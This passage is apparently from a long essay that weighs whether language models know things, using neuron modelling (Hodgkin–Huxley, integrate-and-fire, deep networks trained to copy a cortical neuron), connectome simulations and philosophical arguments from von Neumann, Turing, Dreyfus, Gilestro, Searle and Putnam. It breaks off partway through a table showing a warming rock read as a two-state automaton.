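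Hodgkin and Huxley used powers to match the shape of the currents they recorded. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains that the currents started slowly after a rise in voltage, in an S-shaped curve, but died away exponentially and much faster when the voltage dropped back. Hodgkin and Huxley supposed that several charged particles in the membrane must all be in position before ions can pass, and that passage stops as soon as one of them leaves. If each of four particles is in position with probability n, all four are in position with probability n⁴. The fourth power gives both the slow start and the rapid end. When n climbs from 0 towards 1, it reaches 0.39 after half a time constant, but n⁴ is only 0.02. When n falls from 1 towards 0 at the same speed, n⁴ drops to 0.14 after half a time constant.

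Hodgkin and Huxley then tested the model on something that was not in the data used to fit it. An axon under voltage clamp cannot produce a spike, because the device holds the voltage fixed. When they solved the equations with the voltage free to change, they got a spike with the right time course and threshold, which travelled along the axon as real ones do. This is much better evidence for the model than a close fit to the original measurements.

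Hodgkin and Huxley could not tell from their equations what the gates were. They never mentioned ion channels, as *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out, and their description did not assume any particular structure in the membrane. By the time other researchers established that ions pass through channels made of protein, the equations had been predicting the spike correctly for years.

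The equations also don't cover everything about a nerve impulse. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* examines the common belief that the model describes it completely and accurately. The model treats the impulse as purely electrical, but a passing impulse also slightly changes the axon's thickness and temperature, and the equations have no terms for either.

### A simpler neuron, worked through to a spike

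The leaky integrate-and-fire model goes back to Louis Lapicque in 1907. It has no gates and keeps only the voltage:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − resting voltage) + R × I

Here I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is the time constant, which determines how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. This rule is separate from the equation, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley's equations produce the spike themselves.

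One simulation in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) uses a time constant of 20 milliseconds and excitatory inputs that each raise the voltage by 5 millivolts. A cell with these values might rest at −70 millivolts, have a threshold of −55, and receive an input every 5 milliseconds. Between inputs, the voltage's distance from rest would shrink to 78 per cent of its previous value, because e to the power of −5/20 is 0.78.

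| Time (ms) | Voltage just before the input (mV) | Voltage just after it (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70.0 | −65.0 |
| 5 | −66.1 | −61.1 |
| 10 | −63.1 | −58.1 |
| 15 | −60.7 | −55.7 |
| 20 | −58.9 | −53.9, so the cell spikes |

Without the leak, three inputs would be enough to make the cell spike. If the inputs came every 20 milliseconds instead, the voltage would never rise above about −62 and the cell would never spike. In this model, unlike McCulloch and Pitts's, the same inputs can therefore have different effects depending on how close together they arrive.

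The integrate-and-fire model is also the description of a neuron closest to an artificial unit. To test how close, Beniaguev and colleagues simulated an integrate-and-fire cell with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses, then trained a network with a single hidden unit to predict its spikes. The unit received the last 80 milliseconds of activity at every synapse, as 8,000 ones and zeros. It learned positive weights for the excitatory synapses and negative weights for the inhibitory ones. The weights shrank exponentially with the age of the input, so the researchers could work out the cell's time constant from them.

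The network scored 0.997 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that it rates a random millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a random millisecond without. Guessing would score 0.5. Because spikes are rare, such scores make the predictions look more accurate than they are. The researchers set the network so that it wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2 per cent of the milliseconds without one. That is about two false alarms a second, about as often as the simulated cell itself fired. Many of the false alarms may have been near misses, since the predicted spikes clustered within several milliseconds of the simulated ones.

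### A deep network that copies a detailed model

Most neurons in the cortex are less like an artificial unit than this suggests. They receive their inputs on dendrites, long branching fibres with their own ion channels. Neuroscientists simulate such a cell by dividing it into many short compartments, each with its own equations, similar to Hodgkin and Huxley's. Beniaguev and colleagues used an existing model of this kind, of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. They sent random patterns of spikes to synapses all over the simulated dendrites, then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated output from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond.

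A single artificial unit was far from enough. The network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 units each. It scored 0.991 for predicting spikes and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the voltage at the cell body, with a typical error of 0.7 millivolts. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers. Beniaguev told Quanta Magazine that he had expected three or four (*How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron*, 2021). *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the total at roughly 600 to 900 artificial units for one cell.

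Most of the extra depth was due to NMDA receptors. Many receptors at excitatory synapses open whenever the right chemical arrives, but NMDA receptors also need the voltage around them to be raised already. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbours are active. The current through NMDA receptors also lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units predicted the cell's behaviour just as well, scoring 0.991 and accounting for 95.0 per cent of the variation in voltage.

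They also studied a single dendritic branch in a simulated mouse cell with nine synapses that had NMDA receptors. The order in which the synapses became active affected the voltage at the cell body. A network with only four hidden units predicted the peak voltage for different orders with a correlation of 0.99. One of the four units responded most to inputs that ran from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

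Beniaguev and colleagues modeled a cortical neuron with a seven-layer deep network, but they describe that size as an upper limit because a smaller network might do as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) later matched a detailed model of a layer 5 cortical neuron with a few thousand adjustable numbers, whereas the earlier kind of network needed millions. The newer model's units have slow internal memories, which suit the job better. The number of layers therefore depends partly on the kind of network the researchers chose, so the result doesn't show that a cortical neuron simply is a seven-layer network.

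Neurons and language models also differ in how they learn. When experience changes a neuron's synapses, only the input weights of its equivalent network should change, because the weights in the hidden layers represent the cell's fixed electrical properties. Training a language model changes the weights in every layer.

More important for the parity reply, the network was copying a detailed model rather than a living cell. The model was already a set of equations that ran on a computer, so it was clear that arithmetic could reproduce it. The study shows that a different and much faster calculation gives nearly the same results. If the model leaves out something that matters in the living cell, the network will leave it out as well, and its accuracy score won't reflect the omission.

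### Recordings from human dendrites

Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from living cells in tissue from patients who had surgery for epilepsy or a brain tumour. With one electrode on a neuron's cell body and another on its main dendrite, they found a kind of dendritic spike that nobody had described before. It depends on calcium, since blocking calcium channels abolished it and blocking sodium channels did not.

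An ordinary spike is about the same size however strong the input is. The calcium spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to set them off, and they shrank as the current increased. In one neuron, injecting 260 or 275 picoamps into the dendrite made the cell body fire, but neither weaker nor stronger currents did. Gidon and colleagues could look for a similar decline in 12 neurons, and in four of them more current into the dendrite led to fewer spikes at the cell body.

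A dendrite like this could respond to "one or the other but not both", which takes three McCulloch–Pitts units. A single artificial unit can't do this if it adds up its inputs and responds more strongly the higher the total. Gidon and colleagues tested whether the dendrite could by building a computer model from their recordings and giving it two groups of 25 synapses. Either group alone set off a large calcium spike in the model dendrite, but both together produced only a small one.

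The recordings show the unusual spikes, but the logical operation was seen only in the simulation, not in a living neuron. The simulated operation also takes place in the dendrite, and in more than half of the recorded neurons the calcium spikes never made the cell body fire. Matthew Larkum, who led the work, said in a news item republished by ECN Berlin that almost nothing is known about such dendrites in other species, and that his team lacked information on how they operate when the whole brain is active.

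### Recent tests against living cells

Some recent studies compare their models with recordings. In *NOBLE*, Ghafourpour, Duruisseaux and colleagues (2025) modelled a human interneuron, a cell that mainly influences its neighbours. A neuron often responds differently to the same input, but each set of detailed equations gives only one response. Researchers therefore keep several dozen versions of the model, with different ion-channel values, that fit the recordings about equally well. Ghafourpour and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on 50 such versions. Its predictions for 16 electrical features, such as the number and width of spikes, stayed within the range of the experimental data.

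Schofield, Ghafourpour and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology*, found a weakness in that network. At one current close to the threshold, some versions of the detailed model fired and others did not, but the network never fired. They suggest that it had learned a compromise that matched neither response. Their own network, which produces a range of possible responses to each input, reproduced both. Its results also broadly matched recordings from the two human interneurons they studied, including the shape of the spikes and how the firing rate rises with the current.

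That match is weaker evidence than it seems. The network learned from simulations that researchers had already adjusted to fit features of the recordings, including how the firing rate rises with the current. Schofield and colleagues also say that the spread between versions of a model reflects uncertainty about the right values, not the variation in a living cell from one trial to the next. Both studies used currents from an electrode, while a neuron in the brain receives thousands of inputs through its synapses.

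*Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents* (Burghi, Schapiro and colleagues, 2025) studied two living neurons from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of cells that controls a crustacean's stomach. A computer connected the neurons by injecting currents in place of synapses. The researchers fitted models to recordings from this circuit and used them to predict its voltages and synaptic currents. *BrainFuse* (2026) modelled part of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Networks of Hodgkin–Huxley units matched recordings from the worm more closely than networks of leaky integrate-and-fire units, so the extra biological detail improved the predictions, at least in this case.

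### What the equations hold constant

| Description | What it keeps track of | Examples of what it omits |
|---|---|---|
| McCulloch–Pitts unit | Whether the unit fires at each step | Voltage, and timing within a step |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage | Dendrites, and the shape of the spike |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | The voltage and gates of a stretch of membrane | Synapses, and physical changes such as heat |
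| Detailed layer 5 model | Voltages and gates all over the cell | Chemical modulation, growth and glia |
| Deep network trained on that model | The model's output | Everything the model omits, and how the cell produces the output |

The fourth row omits a lot. Chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine can change, for seconds or longer, how a neuron responds to the same input. Neurons also grow new synapses, lose old ones and replace their ion channels. Glia, the other main cells of the brain, clear away the chemicals that neurons release and help control the potassium around neurons.

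Each of these alters something that the Hodgkin–Huxley equation treats as fixed. For example, a chemical that closes some potassium channels lowers gK, and a build-up of potassium outside the cell changes EK. Some modellers replace a constant with a further equation, so the omissions don't prove that neurons can't be described mathematically. They do mean that nobody yet has the complete description that the parity reply mentions. Researchers have shown that equations can predict the electrical activity of some neurons, often very well, under the conditions tested. Where a neuron's responses vary from trial to trial, equations may be able to give only the probability of each response.

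If its supporters put it as a hypothetical, the parity reply can still work even though current models of neurons are incomplete. Even a complete description, with every modulator and glial cell included, would hardly persuade anyone that people had never known anything. A critic might answer that knowing depends on the chemistry that today's models leave out, but that is a different objection from the arithmetic one.

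Critics also gain little from the fact that matching one cortical neuron takes hundreds of artificial units. This is a good reason not to compare a brain with a language model by counting neurons and artificial units. But the units predict the simulated cell by arithmetic, so their number doesn't show that a neuron does something arithmetic cannot capture.

People who say that a neuron "just computes" go beyond the evidence in a different way. The compartment equations, the seven-layer network and the smaller network of 2023 all produce nearly the same spikes for a layer 5 cell using very different calculations. Accurate predictions therefore don't show which of these calculations the neuron carries out, or whether it carries out any calculation at all.

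## The demand for a formal specification of what brains do

Defenders of language models often challenge sceptics to say exactly what brains do that models don't. Sceptics, in turn, challenge defenders to say what a model does beyond multiplying matrices. A full answer to either challenge would be a formal specification, a description exact enough to build or program a machine from. The challenge to sceptics goes back at least to 1948, when the mathematician John von Neumann turned it into an argument.

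### Von Neumann's challenge

Von Neumann gave his lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948. He said people had often claimed that the human nervous system does things too complicated for any ordinary mechanism, and that some had tried to name examples. He answered with McCulloch and Pitts's theorem that some finite network of simple units can produce any behaviour that can be described "completely and unambiguously" in words. A sceptic who precisely describes an ability that machines supposedly lack has therefore described something that such a network can do.

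For a task with a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs, it is easy to see why. The standard method, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes describes in *Probability Theory* (2003), is to list every combination of inputs for which the answer should be yes, give each one a unit that detects exactly that combination, and add a final unit that fires if any detector does. A network that has to fire when at least two of its three inputs are active needs four detectors, one for each qualifying combination, and the final unit. The method works for any pattern of answers. With five inputs there are 32 combinations and therefore 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible patterns. The one exception is the combination in which every input is silent, which McCulloch and Pitts ruled out and von Neumann left out of his summary.

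The method becomes impractical because each extra input doubles the number of combinations. With 300 inputs there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A much smaller network can sometimes do the same job. For example, a single unit with three excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2 also fires when at least two of them are active. Von Neumann left open whether the network for a given ability would fit inside an organism.

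Jaynes remembered von Neumann putting the challenge more bluntly at Princeton the same year. When someone in the audience suggested that a mere machine can't really think, von Neumann replied that if they would tell him precisely what a machine could not do, "I can always make a machine which will do just that!" Jaynes's book appeared 55 years after the talk, so the wording may not be exact.

Von Neumann's boast is false if taken literally. We can say precisely what it means for a computer program to stop eventually, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Jaynes allows for this by setting aside operations that nobody could complete in a finite number of steps. He also answers doubts about such limits by pointing to the human brain, which does think. The brain shows that some physical system can think, but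 this helps von Neumann only if the brain is a machine in the relevant sense, which is part of what the audience member doubted.

More importantly for the question of knowledge, the theorem is about behaviour. Von Neumann defines what a network does by which input signals lead to which output signals. The theorem gives him a reply to a sceptic who says that no machine could ever answer questions about Texas. But if the sceptic says that a machine could answer every such question and still know nothing, building the machine would not settle the matter.

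Von Neumann also doubted that words would always be the best way to specify an ability. He saw no difficulty in describing how an organism might recognise any two straight-sided triangles as triangles. But people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their sides, or consist only of shading. As the list grows, it becomes less clear what belongs on it. And recognising triangles is a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another. Describing that ability might take thousands or millions of volumes, or more than anyone could write. He suggested that its simplest description might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

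This caution weakens the demand on the sceptic. A sceptic may be unable to specify in words what brains do because the description would be impossibly long, so the failure doesn't show that there is nothing to describe. But it doesn't help show that machines lack the ability, since a network could have it without anyone having described it. Engineers now train networks to recognise objects from examples, without writing von Neumann's catalogue.

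### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Some sceptics argue that people can't be machines because nobody can specify the rules that people live by. Turing (1950) discussed this as the argument from informality of behaviour. His example is a driver who has a rule to stop at red lights and go at green ones, and who meets a traffic light showing both. Stopping may seem safest, but it could cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules to cover every such case.

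He rejected what people concluded from this. As he reconstructed their argument, anyone who lived entirely by fixed rules would be a mere machine, and since nobody lives that way, nobody is a machine. That conclusion does not follow, just as a lack of rain does not prove that a pavement is dry.

Turing suspected that the argument was attractive because people confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", are instructions that a person can be aware of and act on. Laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", are laws of nature as they apply to a person's body. The argument's logic improves if we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, because Turing thought that such laws govern all machines and that anything they govern is some sort of machine. But the sceptic then has to show that people are not subject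 to complete laws of behaviour. We can only look for such laws by scientific observation, and we could never say that we had searched enough.

Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer to show that failing to find the rules behind a behavior is little evidence that there are none. The program used only 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. Although the program followed exact rules, an observer who had only its outputs might have concluded that it followed none.

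A language model has complete laws of behaviour, because its weights and its program fix the probability of every token. But nobody gave it a rule of conduct such as "when someone asks for the capital of Texas, say Austin". Turing expected this of machines that learn. He wrote that their teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also explained how a machine's rules can change even though they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. The rules for learning stay fixed, while the rules that the machine learns are temporary. Training is similar, in that an unchanging program keeps adjusting the weights.

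### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed the doubt about rules into a long-running criticism of artificial intelligence. His main target was a hypothesis of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field. As Hubert and his brother Stuart Dreyfus describe it, Newell and Simon thought that a brain and a suitably programmed computer are the same kind of device, one that produces intelligent behaviour by manipulating symbols according to formal rules.

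Dreyfus argues in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* that people follow such rules mostly as beginners. He describes five stages of learning to drive. A novice changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens for the sound of a straining engine, which is easier to learn from examples than from a description. A competent driver, who has too many details to consider, chooses a plan and ignores whatever doesn't affect it. A proficient driver on a wet bend sees at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert simply slows down, usually without being aware of it.

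Dreyfus says the same of chess, where by one estimate a master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position. He and his brother tested this with Julio Kaplan, a former international junior champion. Kaplan had to add numbers spoken to him at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own over a series of games.

The test was informal and involved one player, but it does suggest that Kaplan could play well without deliberately working through his moves. Dreyfus's conclusion that an expert normally does not calculate at all goes further than the evidence. Turing's distinction allows that Kaplan's brain may have been carrying out an exact procedure he knew nothing about, even though he could not have been consciously applying many rules of conduct.

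Dreyfus also argued that any attempt to model intelligence on rules leads to a regress, according to *Dreyfus*, an online introduction to his thought. Someone applying a rule has to recognise when it applies. If that takes a second rule, the second rule needs a third. This argument doesn't depend on what experts notice, and it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that all understanding consists in consulting rules. It doesn't show that a mechanism can't follow a procedure, because a computer's circuits carry out an instruction without looking up how to do so.

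Neither argument is strong against language models, because they do not depend on hand-written rules for what to say. Dreyfus even thought that simulated neural networks share important features with human skill, including that they need no internal representations. Such a network is still a formal specification, since every step it takes is a calculation. So arithmetic may produce a skill that nobody can state as rules, much as von Neumann suspected.

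Dreyfus argued that anyone who acquires a skill must be able to perceive or imagine a situation, act on it and see how it changes. He allowed that even a disembodied being could master chess by playing on an imagined board. Some sceptics may want to keep this condition, because it lets them point to something specific that models might lack without claiming that skills can't be formalised.

### What the defender has to specify

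A reader called Mark made the opposite demand after Alberto Romero objected, in a newsletter post, to the phrase "AI is just linear algebra". Mark commented that a trained model gets from input to output by adding and multiplying matrices, and that if there was more to it, "it should be possible to specify what that is in technical terms". Romero told him to specify in technical terms how consciousness emerges from brain activity, or intelligence from chemistry, and Mark asked what consciousness had to do with it.

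Mark had a point, because whether a model knows things is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Romero was right that nobody can yet explain intelligence in terms of chemistry, but that did not answer Mark's question. A defender can answer it by pointing to the two steps that researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. These steps are a technical description of what particular multiplications and additions achieve.

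Mark also reported an experiment in which he gave a small model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, the words "It is a truth universally acknowledged" and asked it to continue the story. When he set it to always choose the most probable token, it finished the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* and then gave a dull summary of the romance. As he increased the randomness, it produced variations on the same plot and then, suddenly, gibberish in several languages. Mark took this as a sign that the model was not creative, and pointed out that a human author had turned the same opening into a parody about zombies.

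This kind of argument is better than the appeal to matrices, because a different set of weights could have passed the test. But it concerns only one small model and one very famous sentence. It is also not evidence that the model lacks knowledge, since the model had evidently learned how the novel begins.

Another commenter, Anatol Wegner, thought that defenders were asking for something that already existed. He wrote that every artificial neural network has an exact mathematical description, and that in any other natural science such a description "would be the end of the story". Turing's program poses a problem for this view, because someone with a full listing of it could predict every reply and still have no idea what the program was for.

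### Who has to prove what

If neither side can produce the specification that the other wants, it matters which side has to produce one first. In his 2026 preprint *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro puts most of the burden on the sceptic. He argues that some denials of machine intelligence are unfalsifiable, because the people who make them can't say what evidence would change their minds. They start out convinced that a machine cannot have some ability, and when a machine does what they would accept as evidence of that ability in a person, they call it imitation.

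Gilestro finds the same pattern in how readers responded to Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose poems some white readers refused to believe she had written. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and confirmed that she was the author. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro asks what poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. He stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that the wrongs of slavery have no parallel in disputes about software.

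He proposes a test for sceptics. If models keep improving until they match human experts on new problems, and researchers keep finding more sophisticated representations inside them, at what point would the sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? The sceptic must commit to an answer before the results come in, and it must describe something that researchers could measure and that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal.

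The arithmetic objection fails this test. Every program on a digital computer does arithmetic, so no discovery about what a model can do or how it is organised could satisfy someone who thinks arithmetic rules out knowledge. The objection could still be true. Like the claim that a paper map doesn't know the way home, it depends on what we mean by knowing, so we assess it by argument rather than by experiment. But the sceptic can't present it as something researchers have discovered about language models.

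Gilestro makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as agency without intelligence. In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi argues that intelligence requires processing meanings and that language models process only the form of text, so they have no intelligence. The argument is valid, but its second premise assumes the conclusion if nothing a model did or contained could ever count as processing meaning. Gilestro says he would withdraw this objection if Floridi or a supporter gave a criterion for processing meaning that a model could in principle meet.

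Gilestro's most relevant example for knowledge is a 2025 study in which Loru and colleagues had six language models and a group of non-experts rate the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues still said the models produced an illusion of knowledge, arguing that they relied on associations between words. Gilestro sees this as a double standard. Their concern is still reasonable, because a model may have been trained on what people say about a well-known newspaper without being able to assess its reporting. Researchers could check this by inventing news sites that appear in no training text, and a sceptic who agreed in advance to accept the result would pass Gilestro's test.

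He also gives the complaint a mathematical form. Suppose that a sceptic says that real understanding, E, makes no difference to anything we could observe about a model's behaviour or its insides. Bayes' rule tells us how to revise the probability of E in the light of some data D:

P(E given D) = P(D given E) × P(E) / P(D)

If E makes no difference to the data, then P(D given E) equals P(D), the two cancel, and the probability of E stays where it started. Someone who starts by giving a model a 5 per cent chance of real understanding will still give it 5 per cent after any experiment. This does not prove that E is absent. Gilestro then applies Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not suppose that something exists unless we need to. The same calculation applies to someone who says that a model really knows things but expects nothing different to follow from it.

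Gilestro concludes that people who flatly deny that language models are intelligent now need to argue for that view, because the evidence has removed the presumption in their favour. He describes this as his most contested claim. He uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, and he treats understanding as a separate and disputed matter. A sceptic could therefore accept his whole argument and still deny that models know anything. He grants that people may reasonably stay undecided about understanding if they say what would change their view. He also lists stronger sceptical positions that can meet his test, such as the view that a model's words have no connection to perception and action.

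Hussain and colleagues make a milder complaint, that sceptics often fail to say which capacity models are supposed to lack. Asking sceptics to name that capacity seems the fairest request. Sceptics who say that language models know nothing and defenders who say that they know a great deal should both give reasons, but neither side needs to give a formal specification. We were sure that people knew things long before anyone had recorded from a neuron, and a sceptic can name one relevant difference between people and models without describing everything that brains do.

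### How much of a nervous system researchers can specify

The nervous system closest to being fully specified is that of the worm *C. elegans*. In 1986, John White and colleagues published the wiring of the hermaphrodite's 302 neurons in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 junctions that pass electrical current directly between cells. Forty years later, nobody can work out the worm's behaviour from that wiring diagram alone. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another.

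Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured those effects directly. They used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how other neurons in the worm's head responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on the worm's wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. A map of synapses leaves these signals out.

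The fruit fly has a far larger brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses in one female. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, published the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier version of this map into a working model. They treated more than 125,000 neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire units with identical electrical properties. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the sending neuron's likely neurotransmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited the other. The only number left to adjust was the effect of a single synapse.

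When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons could trigger this movement. They checked the predictions by activating neurons in living flies with light, and many were right. They had similar success with the neurons that make a fly clean its antennae.

It is remarkable that so simple a model predicts anything, and its success suggests that the wiring largely determines some reflexes. But the simulated brain is inactive until someone stimulates it, and it leaves out the cells' shapes and the slow chemical signals that matter so much in the worm. Its connections also never change, so it can't learn, as a living fly can, that a certain smell comes with sugar. It therefore gives sceptics and defenders little help in understanding how a brain stores what it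 has learned.

Brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain closely enough to reproduce what it does, is further off for mammals. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and roughly 500 million synapses, along with activity recordings from about 75,000 of its neurons. A whole mouse brain has around 70 million neurons and a human brain about 86 billion. So in 2026 nobody can produce a working copy of a human brain to meet the demand for a specification of what human brains do.

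Even a successful emulation of a brain might give the right answer about Texas without showing its builders how it did so. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* warns that researchers may come to predict the activity of neurons without understanding how the brain works. The article describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the force of gravity, its outputs implied different laws for different parts of the data. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, by contrast, both predict a spike and explain it.

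### A microprocessor examined as if it were a brain

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much a complete specification reveals. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in early Apple and Atari computers. The simulation tracks all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, which gave them a perfect wiring diagram and a full record of activity, and they could change any part and run the chip again. Neuroscientists can only wish for this when they study brains. Because engineers had designed the chip, Jonas and Kording could also check their conclusions against how it actually works.

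They used three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as examples of behaviour. In one test, they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Some transistors were necessary for starting one game but not the other two. Individual transistors help with simple operations such as adding two binary digits, and each game happens to depend on a different set of transistors, so a researcher would be careless to conclude that any of them is a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

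Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, as researchers look for neurons that respond to a feature of an image. They found some, although the transistors do not process brightness in any useful sense. Other methods picked up real features of the chip, such as its clock signal. None of the methods revealed how the chip works, with one part fetching instructions, another doing arithmetic, and small stores holding numbers in between.

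Some of these methods may work better on a brain than on a chip because the two differ. Many neurons share a job, for instance, so losing one rarely stops everything. Three games are also a narrow sample of what the chip can do. But the study does count against Wegner's view that a complete description leaves nothing more to explain. Jonas and Kording had a complete description of the chip, including every transistor, but still could not explain what the parts were doing using a standard set of scientific tools.

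Researchers who study a language model with published weights are in a similar position, except that no engineer designed the procedures inside it, so they have no blueprint to check against. They can record every multiplication, change any weight and run the model again. But none of the 405 billion learned numbers in Llama 3.1 stands for Austin. To find out how the model arrives at its answer when asked for the capital of Texas, researchers have to experiment on it, much as they do on brains.

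## Whether brains compute or can only be simulated by computers

A critic can answer the parity reply by saying that a computer does arithmetic, while neurons merely behave as equations predict, as planets do. Whether the critic is right depends on what makes a physical process a computation.

### Simulation and implementation

Simulating a system means computing how it would behave, while implementing a computation means physically carrying it out. A computer can simulate a storm by implementing a weather program, but this doesn't make the storm a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* makes the same point about rocks, rivers and ecosystems, which programs can also model. So the fact that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predict the spike is no evidence that an axon solves them.

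A simulation often lacks the properties of the thing it simulates; a simulated storm, for example, makes nothing wet. But a phone that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, because it computes the same sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these two senses of "simulation": producing an approximate description of how another system changes, and computing the same function as another computer. Critics who say that a language model only simulates knowledge therefore have to show that simulating knowledge, unlike simulating addition, doesn't produce the real thing.

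John Searle, the philosopher who devised the Chinese Room, thought it obvious that computers can simulate brains. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 1990), he reasoned that a digital computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a series of steps, including the brain, the weather and the New York stock market. How closely a simulation can match such a system depends on how the system behaves, how much we know about it and how much computing power we have. But Searle's main question was whether the brain itself is a computer, and he did not think a successful simulation would answer it.

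### Searle's wall

Turing defined computation in terms of a machine that reads and writes symbols, such as 0 and 1, on a tape. A home computer instead uses voltages that engineers treat as 0s and 1s. A computer could also be made of cogs or water pipes, and Searle cites Ned Block's example of one made of cats, mice and cheese. He concludes that if a computer is anything to which we can assign 0s and 1s, then everything is a computer. By that definition, he argues, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the structure of the program. He adds that a big enough wall would be running any program that the brain runs.

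Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid this result, but, as Preston points out, he considered another argument more fundamental. Searle argues that being a symbol, unlike having mass, is not a physical property. We might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only for someone who used them that way. Similarly, a voltage is a 1 only for someone who treats it as a 1. On his view, hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks about them, but nothing computes unless someone interprets it as computing. A computer from a shop has a user to interpret it, and Searle asks who the brain's user could be. He concludes that the claim that the brain is a digital computer lacks a clear sense, rather than being false.

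Searle accepts that people sometimes compute, although he thinks their neurons never do. Someone who does long division on paper, for example, consciously follows the steps, and this explains what they write.

This argument is of little use to a critic who wants to contrast brains with language models. Searle holds that a commercial computer is also just an electronic circuit until somebody interprets it. If he is right, the arithmetic in a language model depends on our interpretation as much as any arithmetic in the brain does, so the critic can't say that the machine does arithmetic while the brain merely fits equations. Searle also had separate reasons for denying that computers understand.

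### A rock as a two-state machine

Hilary Putnam had given a detailed proof of a conclusion like Searle's in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof and replies to it. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for which state follows which. One of the simplest has two states, A and B, and switches between them at every step.

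Suppose a rock warms steadily in the sun from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam's proof uses an object's complete physical state, but the rock's temperature is enough to show how the proof works.

| Minute starting at | Rock's temperature (°C) | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 20.0 to 20.1 | A |
| 12:01 | 20.1 to 20.2 | B |
| 12:02 | 20.2 to 20.3 | A |
| 12:03 | 20.3 to 20.4 | B |
| 12:04 | 20.4 to 20.5 | A |
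| 12:05 | 20.5 to 20.6 | B |
| 12:06 | 20.6 to 20.7 | A |

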